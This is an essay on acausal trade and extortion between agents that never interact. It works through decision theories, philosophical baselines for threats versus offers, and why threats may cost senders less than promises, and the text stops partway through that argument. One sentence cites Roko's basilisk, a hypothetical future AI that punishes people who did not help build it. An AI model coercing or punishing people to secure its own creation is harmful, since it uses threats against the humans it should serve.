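# Are threats or good offers more likely in acausal trade with hostile agents?

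## How agents that never meet could trade or threaten

Two agents that can never contact or affect each other might still make a deal if each can predict how the other would act. The same ability might let one extort the other. When some of these agents are hostile, would threats or good offers be more common?

Acausal trade is a deal between agents with no causal contact, in which each acts on its prediction of the other's policy. Acausal extortion relies on the same mutual prediction, without anyone sending a threat. *Acausal Trade*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to an older puzzle in game theory about whether two players who cannot communicate have any reason to cooperate in a game they play only once.

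### The Prisoner's Dilemma and superrationality

That game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tells it as a secret exchange. A buyer and a dealer agree to leave one bag each in a forest, the buyer's holding money and the dealer's holding goods. They will never meet or do business again. Both would rather swap full bags than empty ones, but each would do best by leaving an empty bag and collecting a full one. If the other bag is full, an empty bag gets something for nothing. If the other bag is empty, an empty bag at least avoids being cheated. So both leave empty bags, and both go home worse off than if they had kept the bargain. Hofstadter's standard version has these payoffs:

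| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. The argument for defecting is based on comparing the rows on the assumption that the other player's move stays fixed. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, identifies this assumption as the one behind the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

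Hofstadter thought the assumption was wrong for players who reason alike. In a column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each was to make a single choice in isolation, which would be played against each of the other nineteen for the payoffs above, in dollars. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning settles the question at all, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Pure reasoners will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. To those who thought this was voodoo, he replied that neither child's answer influences the other's, and that they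 match because the arithmetic is the same in both places.

Fourteen of the twenty players defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. The result does not refute the argument, which concerns players who reason alike, but it suggests that bright people who are told the others are about equally bright do not necessarily reason alike.

### Three decision theories against a near-copy

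The disagreement between Hofstadter and his friends is also a disagreement in decision theory, the study of how an agent should rank its options. An example is a game with the same payoffs in which the opponent is a near-copy of the agent and makes the same choice nine times in ten.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, judges an action only by what it causes. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the near-copy's move, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *q* to the near-copy cooperating. Cooperating then yields 3*q* on average, and defecting yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1, so defecting is better by *q* + 1, whatever *q* is. Many decision theorists accept this conclusion even against a perfect copy, according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which argues against them.

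Under evidential decision theory, an agent asks what it should expect *given* that it acts in a certain way. Given that it cooperates, its near-copy probably cooperates too, and the average payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Given that it defects, the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the two choices match more than five times in seven, so the copies need not be perfect.

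Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches cooperation in another way. The agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that runs in more than one place. Against an exact copy, both players get 3 if the procedure returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". Functional decision theory, a close relative, gives the same advice for much the same reason. If the other player is only a near-copy, the two choices are still linked, but less strongly.

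Evidential and updateless agents can act differently when a choice is correlated with an outcome it doesn't affect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading agent that may be about to lose $150 million in a corporate scandal. A researcher who can predict the agent, and who knows whether the scandal is real, demands $100 million. He sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though it has no effect on whether there is one. Acting on correlations can make an agent easier to exploit as well as easier to cooperate with.

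An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, and this matters for threats. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses a thought experiment that shows the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent that has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. But a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average across the two outcomes, so an updateless agent pays.

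Oesterheld argues that isolation protects the correlation acausal trade needs, even though it makes such trade sound impossible. Suppose a postal worker who is nearly always right tells a player in a game like Hofstadter's that almost everyone else will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly evidence about the others, and the case for cooperating collapses. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Two civilisations that cannot observe each other get no such report, so it cannot weaken the correlation between their choices.

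### A trade, step by step

Most of this literature considers a universe that is infinite, or at least large enough to hold many civilisations that can never reach one another. In an example adapted from Oesterheld, civilisation A cares about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it from its own region. Further effort there is worth 1 unit to A. The same effort spent on art and science would be worth 100 units to civilisation B, which cares about how interesting the world is, including in places it can't reach. B's region is already full of interesting things but also full of suffering that B could easily relieve, so B faces the same choice in reverse. If both help each other, each gets 100. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 101. These payoffs have the same order as those in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

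For the exchange to happen, A must first give some probability to B's existence. It will have no direct evidence, so it has to reason about which kinds of minds tend to arise. According to LessWrong, a superintelligence might expect others to exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. A can spread its effort over many possible partners according to how likely each is, but doubt reduces the gains from trade. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models two kinds of agent that can invest in each other's aims. When the value of resources grows with their square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability each side assigns to the other, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gain. When the value grows with the logarithm of resources, the gains fall more slowly.

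A must also know what B wants, and B must care about what happens in A's region. If B cared only about its own surroundings, A would have nothing to give it. People already care about suffering in distant countries and past centuries, so concern for places an agent can never visit would not be unusual. If one side is weaker, it must be able to do something that the stronger side values enough to do something in return.

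Next, A has to predict B's policy. A might know B's source code, simulate B, or share enough of B's mental architecture to use itself as a model. Or A might know only that B is a capable optimiser with certain aims, and work out the best policy for such an agent.

Finally, B must predict A, and its help must depend on the prediction. Otherwise B would be just as likely to help if A did nothing, and A would do better to keep its effort for itself. A gives up 1 unit for a chance at 100, so it should help if B's probability of helping is more than one percentage point higher given that A helps than given that A does not. That difference already accounts for doubts about whether B exists, predicts well, and would reciprocate. One argument on LessWrong is that A could not exploit B by waiting for it to commit and then backing out, because a good enough predictor would foresee this and never commit.

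Similarity can replace explicit prediction. Treutlein distinguishes acausal trade, in which agents simulate one another to reach an agreement, from evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) points out that this evidence weakens as the agents become less alike. It is also specific to each decision, because two agents that make the same choice in one case might not in the next.

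Hofstadter's argument covers only symmetric games, in which all players face the same choice. Partners with different aims and powers will rarely be in such a game. Fourny extends the argument to asymmetric games by repeatedly eliminating every outcome that gives some player less than it could guarantee itself. At most one outcome survives, and in some games none does. When one survives, no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The method assumes that the players predict each other perfectly.

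### From a reward to a harm

Suppose B's policy is instead to destroy something A values, in B's own region, if it predicts that A will not help. B is now the sender of a threat, which is a policy of harming the receiver if it does not comply. B's earlier policy of helping A if it predicted that A would help was a promise, which is a policy of benefiting the receiver if it complies. A is the receiver in both cases. A must still believe that B may exist, B must still know what A cares about, and each must still predict the other.

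If the harm is as large as the reward was, A's incentive does not change either. With perfect prediction on both sides, A's payoffs are:

| B's policy | A complies | A refuses | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Threat of 100 | 0 | −99 | 99 |

If B did not exist, A would have 1. The promise raises this to 100, while the threat lowers it to 0 even when A complies and the threatened harm never occurs.

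Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that is close to acausal extortion but still involves some contact. A researcher builds a computer virus that would cost both himself and a trading agent at least $150 million, and that the agent can disarm by paying him $100 million. He is cautious and releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay, so whether he makes the threat depends on his prediction of the agent's policy. In acausal extortion there is no virus or message, and the target has to work out the demand for itself. An example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it.

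It is less clear whether this works when similarity alone links the agents. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter to evidential cooperation, because nobody makes an explicit threat, but allows that threats might matter for the same reason bargaining does. Agents still have to settle on some division of the gains, and what each could do to the other may affect which division they settle on.

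### Agents that interact later and agents that never do

How isolated the two agents are also matters. In *“Fully” acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) compares a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. The players decide without contact in both cases, but only the copy in the next room will interact with the player afterwards. Armstrong reserves the term "fully" acausal trade for agents that will never interact. He made this distinction because his method for breaking acausal trade works on the copy in the next universe but fails on the copy in the next room.

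One commenter replied that the next-room case is mostly not acausal, because expectations about later dealings dominate it. Another thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases. The distinction matters for threats because a sender in the next room can later hurt the receiver in person, and may have a reputation to protect or retaliation to fear. A sender in another universe doesn't have to worry about reputation or retaliation, but it can act only on its own region, so it can threaten only what the receiver values there.

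### The objection that no such influence exists

A causal decision theorist can reject all of this because A's choice has no effect on B. Whatever B does, A does better to save its effort, and a threat from beyond A's causal reach gives A no reason to comply. This position has wide support. Oesterheld, who rejects it, cites a survey of professional philosophers, published by Bourget and Chalmers in 2014, that included Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take a smaller prize as well, and a predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the smaller prize. About 30% of respondents favoured taking both, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

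Agents that follow causal decision theory have a reason to bind themselves in advance. If such an agent expects someone to copy it tonight and pit it against the copies tomorrow, it should commit now to cooperating, because its present choice will cause the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld notes that this reasoning does not extend to distant civilisations, which did not get their decision procedures from any future version of the agent. Updateless decision theory, one of the alternatives, is also incomplete. It depends on a formal account of what it means to suppose that a procedure returned a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

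The dispute is about what a rational agent should do, so agents elsewhere might still act on correlations and deal with one another on that basis. But if only the causal effects of a choice matter, a rational agent has no reason to yield to an acausal threat or accept an acausal promise, so there is no point in comparing them. The following sections are about which kind of offer acausal influence would favour if it is real.

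## What counts as a bad offer, and what "more likely" means

A promise and a threat of the same size give civilisation A the same incentive, so we cannot tell from the incentive which is the bad offer. They differ in how well off each leaves A compared with a world without B. That comparison works if B would otherwise ignore A. If B is already helping or harming A for its own reasons, the baseline has to be what B would have done anyway.

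### Extortion as a short game

Three moves are enough to describe extortion between agents in contact. The sender either makes a threat or leaves things alone, which produces the default outcome. If it threatens, the receiver surrenders or resists. If the receiver resists, the sender carries out the threat or backs down. This is extortion if the payoffs meet four conditions:

- Surrender is the sender's best outcome, since the threat would otherwise be pointless.
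- Surrender is worse for the receiver than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the sender than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the receiver than the default.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, gives an example that meets all four. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

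| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Default, no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob surrenders | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob resists and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob resists and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The last of the four conditions separates extortion from ordinary haggling. A shopper who names a price also threatens, in a sense, to leave if the seller refuses. But if she leaves, the seller still has his goods and is no worse off than if she had never come in, whereas Bob loses everything if the threat against him is carried out.

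Extortion and trade offers are otherwise hard to tell apart. Once Bob believes that Alice will press the button unless he pays, they have something to bargain over, because together they will have $9,500 if she presses it and $20,000 if he pays. Her demand gives her $1,500 of the $10,500 difference and Bob the other $9,000. This is why *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* likewise finds little difference between extortion and a trade offer apart from the default point. Alice's demand is generous to Bob compared with what he gets if she presses the button, but it moves $1,000 from him to her compared with the default.

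In acausal extortion, a pair of policies replaces the three moves. Alice announces nothing and never sees Bob refuse, but she presses the button if she predicts that he would not pay. The payoffs are the same as before, except that there is no equivalent of backing down, because if Alice would not press the button after predicting a refusal, she has no threatening policy.

### Defining the default point

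*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests the default might be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. The essay defines three kinds of dealing. Positive-sum trade makes both sides better off than the default. Extortion is a threat to make the other side worse off than the default unless it gives up something such as money or time. Retaliation makes both sides worse off, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

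Taken literally, this account of the default is circular. An agent that maximises its own utility will make a threat whenever doing so increases that utility, so the threat would become part of the default. We can avoid the circularity by defining the default as what the sender would do if it could not influence the receiver. Alice would then have no reason to spend $500 on hurting Bob, so she would not press the button.

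Another test uses a term from the study of negotiation, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which means the best a party can do for itself without a deal. On this test, an offer is extortion if the sender would do something worse for itself than this alternative to influence the receiver. Alice's best alternative is to keep her $10,000, and pressing the button would leave her with $9,500, so her demand is extortion.

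The negotiation test and the four conditions both fail to identify extortion when the sender loses nothing by carrying out the threat. If Alice lost nothing by pressing the button, she would be indifferent about pressing it, and neither approach would count her demand as extortion. The definition in *Factors of extortion scenarios* covers this case because it requires only that carrying out the threat does not benefit the sender. The default point covers it too, as long as Alice would do nothing when indifferent.

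Some useful institutions also count as extortion under these definitions. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens anyone who would by default walk past, yet most people gain from it because they may one day need help. The essay therefore suggests asking whether the average agent is better off in a world with a given mechanism than in one without it. The terms "good offer" and "bad offer" apply the same comparison to the receiver rather than the average agent.

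"Threat" and "promise" describe the form of a policy, while "good offer" and "bad offer" describe its effect on the receiver. A policy that contains a threat can therefore be a good offer. Suppose a sender rewards compliance with 30 and punishes refusal with 100, and complying reduces the receiver's payoff by 10. Philosophers call such a mixture a throffer. It is a good offer for a receiver that always complies, which ends up 20 above its default, but a bad offer for one that complies less than five times in six.

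### Nozick's baseline

Philosophers have argued about this comparison since Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account in six conditions: (1) the coercer aims to stop the victim from doing something; (2) the coercer communicates a claim to the victim; (3) the claim is that doing the thing would bring a consequence that makes doing it less desirable; (4) the victim finds the claim credible; (5) the victim doesn't do the thing; and (6) part of the victim's reason is to avoid the consequence.

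Acausal extortion does not meet all of these conditions, because nobody communicates a claim. The requirement that the victim give in is also awkward here, because it means a threat the receiver defies is not coercion, but threats do the most damage when the receiver defies them and the sender carries them out.

Nozick's way of telling threats from offers is more useful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick's test compares the consequence the recipient likes less with a baseline. The robber's proposal is a threat because a passer-by who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer because a customer who pays nothing normally gets no holiday.

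Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. These differ in his best-known case, in which a slave owner beats his slave every day for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

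Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case, not only those in which the two baselines differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an ordinary warning about an unpaid electricity bill would then count as coercion, because customers would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer preferred a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, rejected moral baselines. He argued that people who ask whether capitalist wages are coercive want a reason to approve or disapprove of them, and that a definition cannot provide one if it requires the moral question to be settled first.

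Several of these baselines are hard to use for agents that have never been in contact. Such agents have no past dealings to establish what is normal between them. A moral baseline would require an account of what distant civilisations owe one another, and people who disagreed about that would count different numbers of threats in the same facts.

Comparing a proposal with what would have happened otherwise requires neither history nor a shared morality. Zimmerman makes this comparison for the highway robber, whose demand is a threat whatever he has done to his victim in the past. Harry Frankfurt proposed a similar rule, which compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A course handout titled *Coercion* (2026) calls this the subtraction baseline. The default point removes less, because it takes away only the sender's influence over the receiver,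 and the sender still does whatever it would do for its own reasons.

Measured from the default point, the slave owner's proposal counts as a good offer. He beats the slave regardless of what the slave does, so he would go on doing so if he could not influence the slave, and his proposal leaves the slave better off than that. This doesn't excuse the owner, but it means that a sender whose default is cruel can make a good offer simply by being less cruel, which matters when the senders are hostile agents. Zimmerman's own baseline is stricter with such senders. If an employer prevents people from leaving an island and then offers them work for very low pay, Zimmerman compares the offer with what they could get if the employer stopped interfering.

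### Hard cases

Two offers can give the receiver the same payoffs but have different defaults. Suppose a man plays loud music and offers to turn it down for $10. His neighbour can put up with the noise or pay $10 for quiet. If the man plays the music because he loves it, he would play it anyway, and his offer is a good one. If he plays it only so that people will pay him to stop, there would be no noise without the prospect of payment, and his offer is a bad one. The receiver has to know the sender's motive to tell the two apart.

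Blackmail with photographs is harder to classify. Suppose a photographer takes pictures of a couple having an affair and sells the pictures to them for a large sum. If he followed them in order to do this, the offer is bad, because he would otherwise have taken no pictures. If the couple wandered into a shot of something else, the answer depends on what he would otherwise have done with it. His offer to suppress the shot for a fee is good if he would have published it, because he is giving up a sale to protect them, and bad if he would have thrown it away. This doesn't depend on whether he may lawfully publish the picture, though the law does matter in some moral accounts. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, blackmail can be illegitimate on such accounts because it ties a legitimate act to a demand in an improper way.

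Any test that looks at one sender at a time fails in another version of the case. Suppose no photographer goes looking for affairs, but those who happen to work where affairs are common earn extra money, and the rest go out of business. Each surviving photographer can truthfully say he took his pictures for other reasons. Yet if couples never paid, fewer photographers would be working in those places.

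The sender's reasons also separate threats from warnings. A companion handout on Nozick, also titled *Coercion* (2026), considers an employer who announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer makes it to discourage the vote and would rather stay open or does not care either way. It is a warning if the employer would rather close than deal with a union and only wants to inform the workers. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to discourage the vote. By the default point, this is not a bad offer, because the business would close after a vote for the union even if the employer could not influence the vote.

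Threats to withhold help show why the default point is not the same as what would happen if the sender were absent. In an example Zimmerman borrows from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, a donor who has given money to a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his cause may be just, but Zimmerman still counts this as a coercive threat. Under one of Lyons's conditions, a proposal can be coercive if the recipient knows that the proposer would have given the same thing on easier terms if there had been no chance to trade. If the donor would have kept giving, the college is worse off because he found a way to use his money as leverage.

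The two civilisations from the previous section can be in the same position. B's promise was a good offer because B would otherwise have done nothing for A. But suppose B already relieves suffering in its own region because it wants to. A's default is then 101 rather than 1, since A gets B's help and also saves its own effort. If B makes its help conditional, A gets 100 by complying and 1 by refusing. The payoffs are the same as before, but the policy is now a bad offer because both are below A's default.

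A bad offer can be fair, as the donor's case suggests. Suppose one of two housemates does all the cleaning because she minds the mess slightly more, and she threatens to stop unless he does half. She would keep cleaning if she had no influence over him, so her threat is a bad offer for him, but many people would side with her. On some views of the default, many boycotts by the American civil rights movement also extorted fair treatment.

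The result also depends on which influence one takes away. Nozick imagined a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now demands an unpleasant task as well. If the supplier could not influence the addict at all, he would keep the drug, so even the new terms are better than the default. If he could do everything except demand the task, he would sell for $20 as before, so the new terms are worse. Nozick called the proposal a threat. Lyons's condition supports the same judgment, because it removes only the new exchange. Under this condition, the cause of a price rise also matters. A shop that raises its prices because its customers have nowhere else to go would otherwise have sold at the old price, but a shop that raises them because its costs have gone up would not.

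The same difficulty arises whenever two sides divide a gain. Suppose one person has water, another has food, and both will die unless they trade. A deal is worth ten units in total, and the owner of the water insists on nine. The owner of the food would gain one unit compared with both of them dying, but lose four compared with an even split. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* uses "brinksmanship" for a threat to wreck a deal unless the other side offers more, and "extortion" for a threat to hurt someone unless they hand something over.

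If the owner of the water had no influence, there would be no trade and both would die. Compared with that default, the demand for nine units counts as a good offer. One can object that neither of them would ever let that happen, which makes it a strange baseline. Using the even split instead would require the two sides to agree beforehand on what is fair. It would also make more offers count as bad than using no deal as the baseline.

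People in ordinary disputes try to change the default because they know much depends on it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union held that countries could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A negotiator who claims he may be unable to restrain his own army is trying to make an attack look like the default, so that calling it off looks like a favour.

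Distant agents cannot argue with one another in this way, but a sender might be able to change itself. If it rebuilt itself to enjoy harming those who refuse it, it would harm them for its own sake, and we would mistake its threats for warnings. We can avoid this by comparing its offer with what it would have done before the change, whenever it made the change to gain influence. A neighbour who plays music only so that people will pay him to stop is using the same trick on a small scale.

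### Four readings of "more likely"

Even people who agree on the default point can disagree about whether bad offers are more likely than good ones, because "more likely" could refer to any of these quantities:

- The share of conceivable offers that are bad, out of all the conditional policies that some possible sender might have.
- The share of offers made that are bad, out of the policies that senders actually adopt.
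- The share of offers accepted that are bad, out of those with which the receiver complies.
- The expected value of all the offers together, which counts each by its probability and by how much it helps or harms the receiver.

The share of offers that are threats is the right measure of how civilisations behave towards one another. But deciding whether to take distant senders into account at all requires the expected value of their offers, since a single severe threat can outweigh many small favours.

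These quantities can differ widely. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible senders would threaten the receiver on Alice's terms, with a demand of 1,000, a harm of 10,000 and an execution cost of 500. The other ten would each offer a trade worth 100 to the receiver. The receiver accepts every trade, and the senders correctly estimate the compliance probability *p*.

Before anyone acts, 90% of conceivable offers are bad. But the ninety will threaten only if *p* is above one in three, because each would gain 1,000 if the receiver complies and lose 500 if it refuses. The ratio of possible gain to possible loss is therefore two to one, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists a high ratio as one of three conditions for extortion to work well.

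If *p* is 0.5, all ninety threaten, and 90% of the offers made are bad. The receiver gives in to about 45 threats and accepts ten trades, so 82% of the offers it accepts are bad. It loses 5,500 per threat on average, which is half of 1,000 plus half of 10,000. In total, it loses 495,000 from the threats and gains 1,000 from the trades.

If *p* is 0.1, none of the ninety threatens, so the receiver gets only the ten good offers and gains 1,000. The senders are no kinder than before, but a population that looked overwhelmingly hostile now produces only trade.

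Suppose that *p* is still 0.1 but one of the ninety threatens whether or not it benefits from doing so. The receiver then loses 1,000 one time in ten and 10,000 nine times in ten, for an expected loss of 9,100.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.1, and one sender threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable offers that are bad | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Offers made that are bad | 90% | 0% | 9% |
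| Offers accepted that are bad | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Expected value to the receiver | −494,000 | +1,000 | −8,100 |

In the last column, almost all completed deals are trades, yet the receiver would be better off if none of the senders existed. The gains from the trades outweigh the harm from the lone threatener only if the chance that the threatener exists is below about 11%.

The receiver loses most when it complies just often enough to attract threats. If it complies less than one time in three, it faces no threats. Just above that rate, all ninety threaten and it refuses about two-thirds of them, for an expected loss of about 630,000. A receiver that always pays loses only 90,000.

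Mistaken predictions can be even worse, because the senders act on their own estimate of *p*. If the ninety senders believe that *p* is 0.5 but the receiver refuses everyone, the receiver loses 900,000.

The expected values also depend on the assumption that a threatened harm is a hundred times as large as the benefit of a trade. If each trade were worth 10,000, the ten trades would be worth 100,000. That is much more than the expected harm from the lone threatener, but still far less than the expected harm from the ninety threats at *p* = 0.5. The percentages in the table would not change, so someone could be right about how common threats are and still be wrong about whether the receiver gains or loses.

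We also can't tell from the number of threats how many senders are hostile. The ninety who make threats are hostile because they would harm the receiver for gain. But some of the ten traders may be hostile too, if their aims conflict with the receiver's and they still have something to exchange.

### The many-gods objection

The example starts from a list of 100 senders, but nobody has such a list. In an infinite universe, or among all conceivable agents, there may be infinitely many senders of each kind. For every agent that would punish A for failing to help it, we can describe another that would punish A for helping.

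The objection has a long history in religion. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as if God exists, because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by doing so. Critics replied that many gods are conceivable, including gods who punish those who believe for the sake of a reward. Pascal's argument gives no reason to prefer one god to another. Similarly, an argument that one particular distant agent will punish A gives A no reason to obey until A has considered rival agents with opposite demands.

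The objection is decisive if "more likely" means a larger share of conceivable offers. If there are infinitely many threats and infinitely many promises, one can list them alternately, and half of any long stretch of the list will be threats. One can also list two threats for every promise without leaving any out, and then two-thirds of any long stretch will be threats. Since the share depends on the order of the list, counting can't determine which kind of offer is more likely. An answer requires a probability measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each group of possible senders so that the weights add up to one.

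The objection also affects what the receiver should do. Suppose one possible sender will inflict a harm of 10,000 unless A takes a certain action, and another will inflict the same harm if A takes it. A's incentive to take the action is 10,000 times the difference between the two senders' probabilities, so it is zero if the probabilities are equal. In that case, neither threat makes A more likely to comply, and neither sender gains from making one. A sender that threatens only for gain would not make one, but a sender that threatens regardless would still be dangerous, because whatever A does will go against one sender's demand.

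A practical version of the objection is that A could not work through all the possibilities, even if doing so would give a definite answer. There are far more conceivable agents than any mind could model one by one, and each is so improbable that A has better uses for its time.

The usual reply is that some possible senders are more probable than others. The earlier example of acausal trade relied on this, because A had to reason about which kinds of minds tend to arise. There are recognisable reasons why agents that want resources, knowledge or less suffering would arise, but no such reason for a conceivable agent that wants apples on one particular hillside and will torture people to get them there. Most conceivable senders also fail at least one of the other requirements of acausal trade, such as being able to predict A, so A can reason about a few broad types and ignore the rest.

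Simplicity alone would not be enough, because "help me" and "do not help me" are about equally simple demands. A also needs evidence about what agents want. If more agents want suffering reduced than increased, demands to reduce it will outweigh demands to increase it, and A's incentives will no longer cancel out. A's evidence comes from one planet's history and general arguments about what minds are likely to want, so its weights will be rough.

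How rough the estimates of the weights can be without changing the answer depends on what "more likely" means. In the 100-sender example at *p* = 0.5, good offers would make up half of the offers made if each trader were nine times as probable as each threatener, but the expected value would break even only if each trader were 495 times as probable. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to tell how common bad offers are but not whether they do more harm than the good offers do good.

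Even exact weights may not settle the expected value. Suppose each possible sender in a series is half as probable as the one before but threatens three times the harm. The weights add up to one, so the share of bad offers is well defined. But each sender adds one and a half times as much expected harm as the one before it, so the total grows without limit. To avoid this, either the harm a sender can do must be bounded or the probabilities must fall faster than the harms grow. Distant senders can act only in their own regions, which bounds the harm if each region is finite and the receiver's concern for it is too.

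## The argument that threats are cheaper than good offers

In the example with 100 senders, 90 were potential threateners, but that number was only an assumption. The main argument for expecting something like it is that threats cost their senders less than good offers do. It has four premises:

- A threat costs its sender something only when it fails, and a promise only when it succeeds.
- Harm is cheaper to produce than benefit.
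- A threat can work even if the two sides have no interests in common.
- The receiver has more to lose than to gain.

These premises come mostly from work on people and states, which can deliver a demand and see how the other side responds. Distant agents can do neither, so some of the premises might not hold for them.

### Paying for failure or for success

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained that someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess. But someone who threatens to blow up both sides, when a threat of mere discomfort would have been enough, usually loses nothing by it, because the other side complies and the threat doesn't have to be carried out.

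The political scientist David Baldwin extended this argument in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). A bigger threat is more likely to succeed, so the sender is less likely to have to carry it out, and big threats therefore use few of the sender's resources. A bigger promise is also more likely to succeed, but then the sender has to keep it, which uses a lot of resources. A sender that is unsure whether it will succeed thus has reason to make larger threats and smaller promises.

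Alice's expected gain from the threat is $1,000*p* − $500(1 − *p*), which, as before, is positive only if the compliance probability *p* is above 1/3. Suppose she could instead promise Bob $600 for a favour that is worth $1,000 to her and costs him $500 of trouble. If he accepts nine times in ten, her expected gain from the promise is 0.9 × ($1,000 − $600) = $360. The threat has a higher expected gain only if *p* is above about 0.57.

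Bob may be able to retaliate. In a variation from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. Her threat now breaks even at a *p* of about 0.71 and beats the $360 promise only when *p* is above about 0.82.

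The table shows what each offer is worth to Alice on average if all three have the same chance of success.

| Chance of success | Threat | Threat, if Bob retaliates | Promise of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −$50 | −$1,450 | $120 |
| 0.5 | $250 | −$750 | $200 |
| 0.7 | $550 | −$50 | $280 |
| 0.9 | $850 | $650 | $360 |

The threat beats the promise above about 0.45 if Bob can't retaliate and above about 0.81 if he can. Alice never loses money by making a promise here, because she pays only when she gets something worth more.

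This is why Baldwin expected senders to prefer promises when success is unlikely. Governments can enforce laws with threats because most people would obey anyway, and punishing the few who don't takes fewer resources than rewarding everyone who does. Threats also suit deterrence, since a person who must avoid one act can still do almost anything else. A distant sender usually wants something more specific, such as a share of another civilisation's resources. The receiver is unlikely to provide that unprompted, so on Baldwin's reasoning the sender should favour a promise.

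Baldwin also cited evidence that people overestimate how often their attempts at influence will succeed, which would make threats more common than they ought to be. An agent that can predict others well enough for acausal trade should be less prone to this mistake. We can't easily check any of this against history, because successful threats leave little to observe, while failed threats and kept promises are easy to see.

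### Using the same threat again

Threats have another advantage if many receivers are likely to comply. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) points out that when a receiver obeys a threat, the sender doesn't use the punishment and can threaten with it again. A sender who promises rewards has to give one each time someone complies.

Suppose that Alice has one button, which works once, and demands $1,000 from each of ten people like Bob. Each has a 90% chance of paying, independently of the others, and if several refuse, she picks one of them at random to punish. On average, she collects $9,000 and spends about $326 on pressing the button. Ten promises of $600 with the same success rate would net her only $3,600. Someone who refuses still has about a 65% chance of losing everything, so paying $1,000 is still cheaper.

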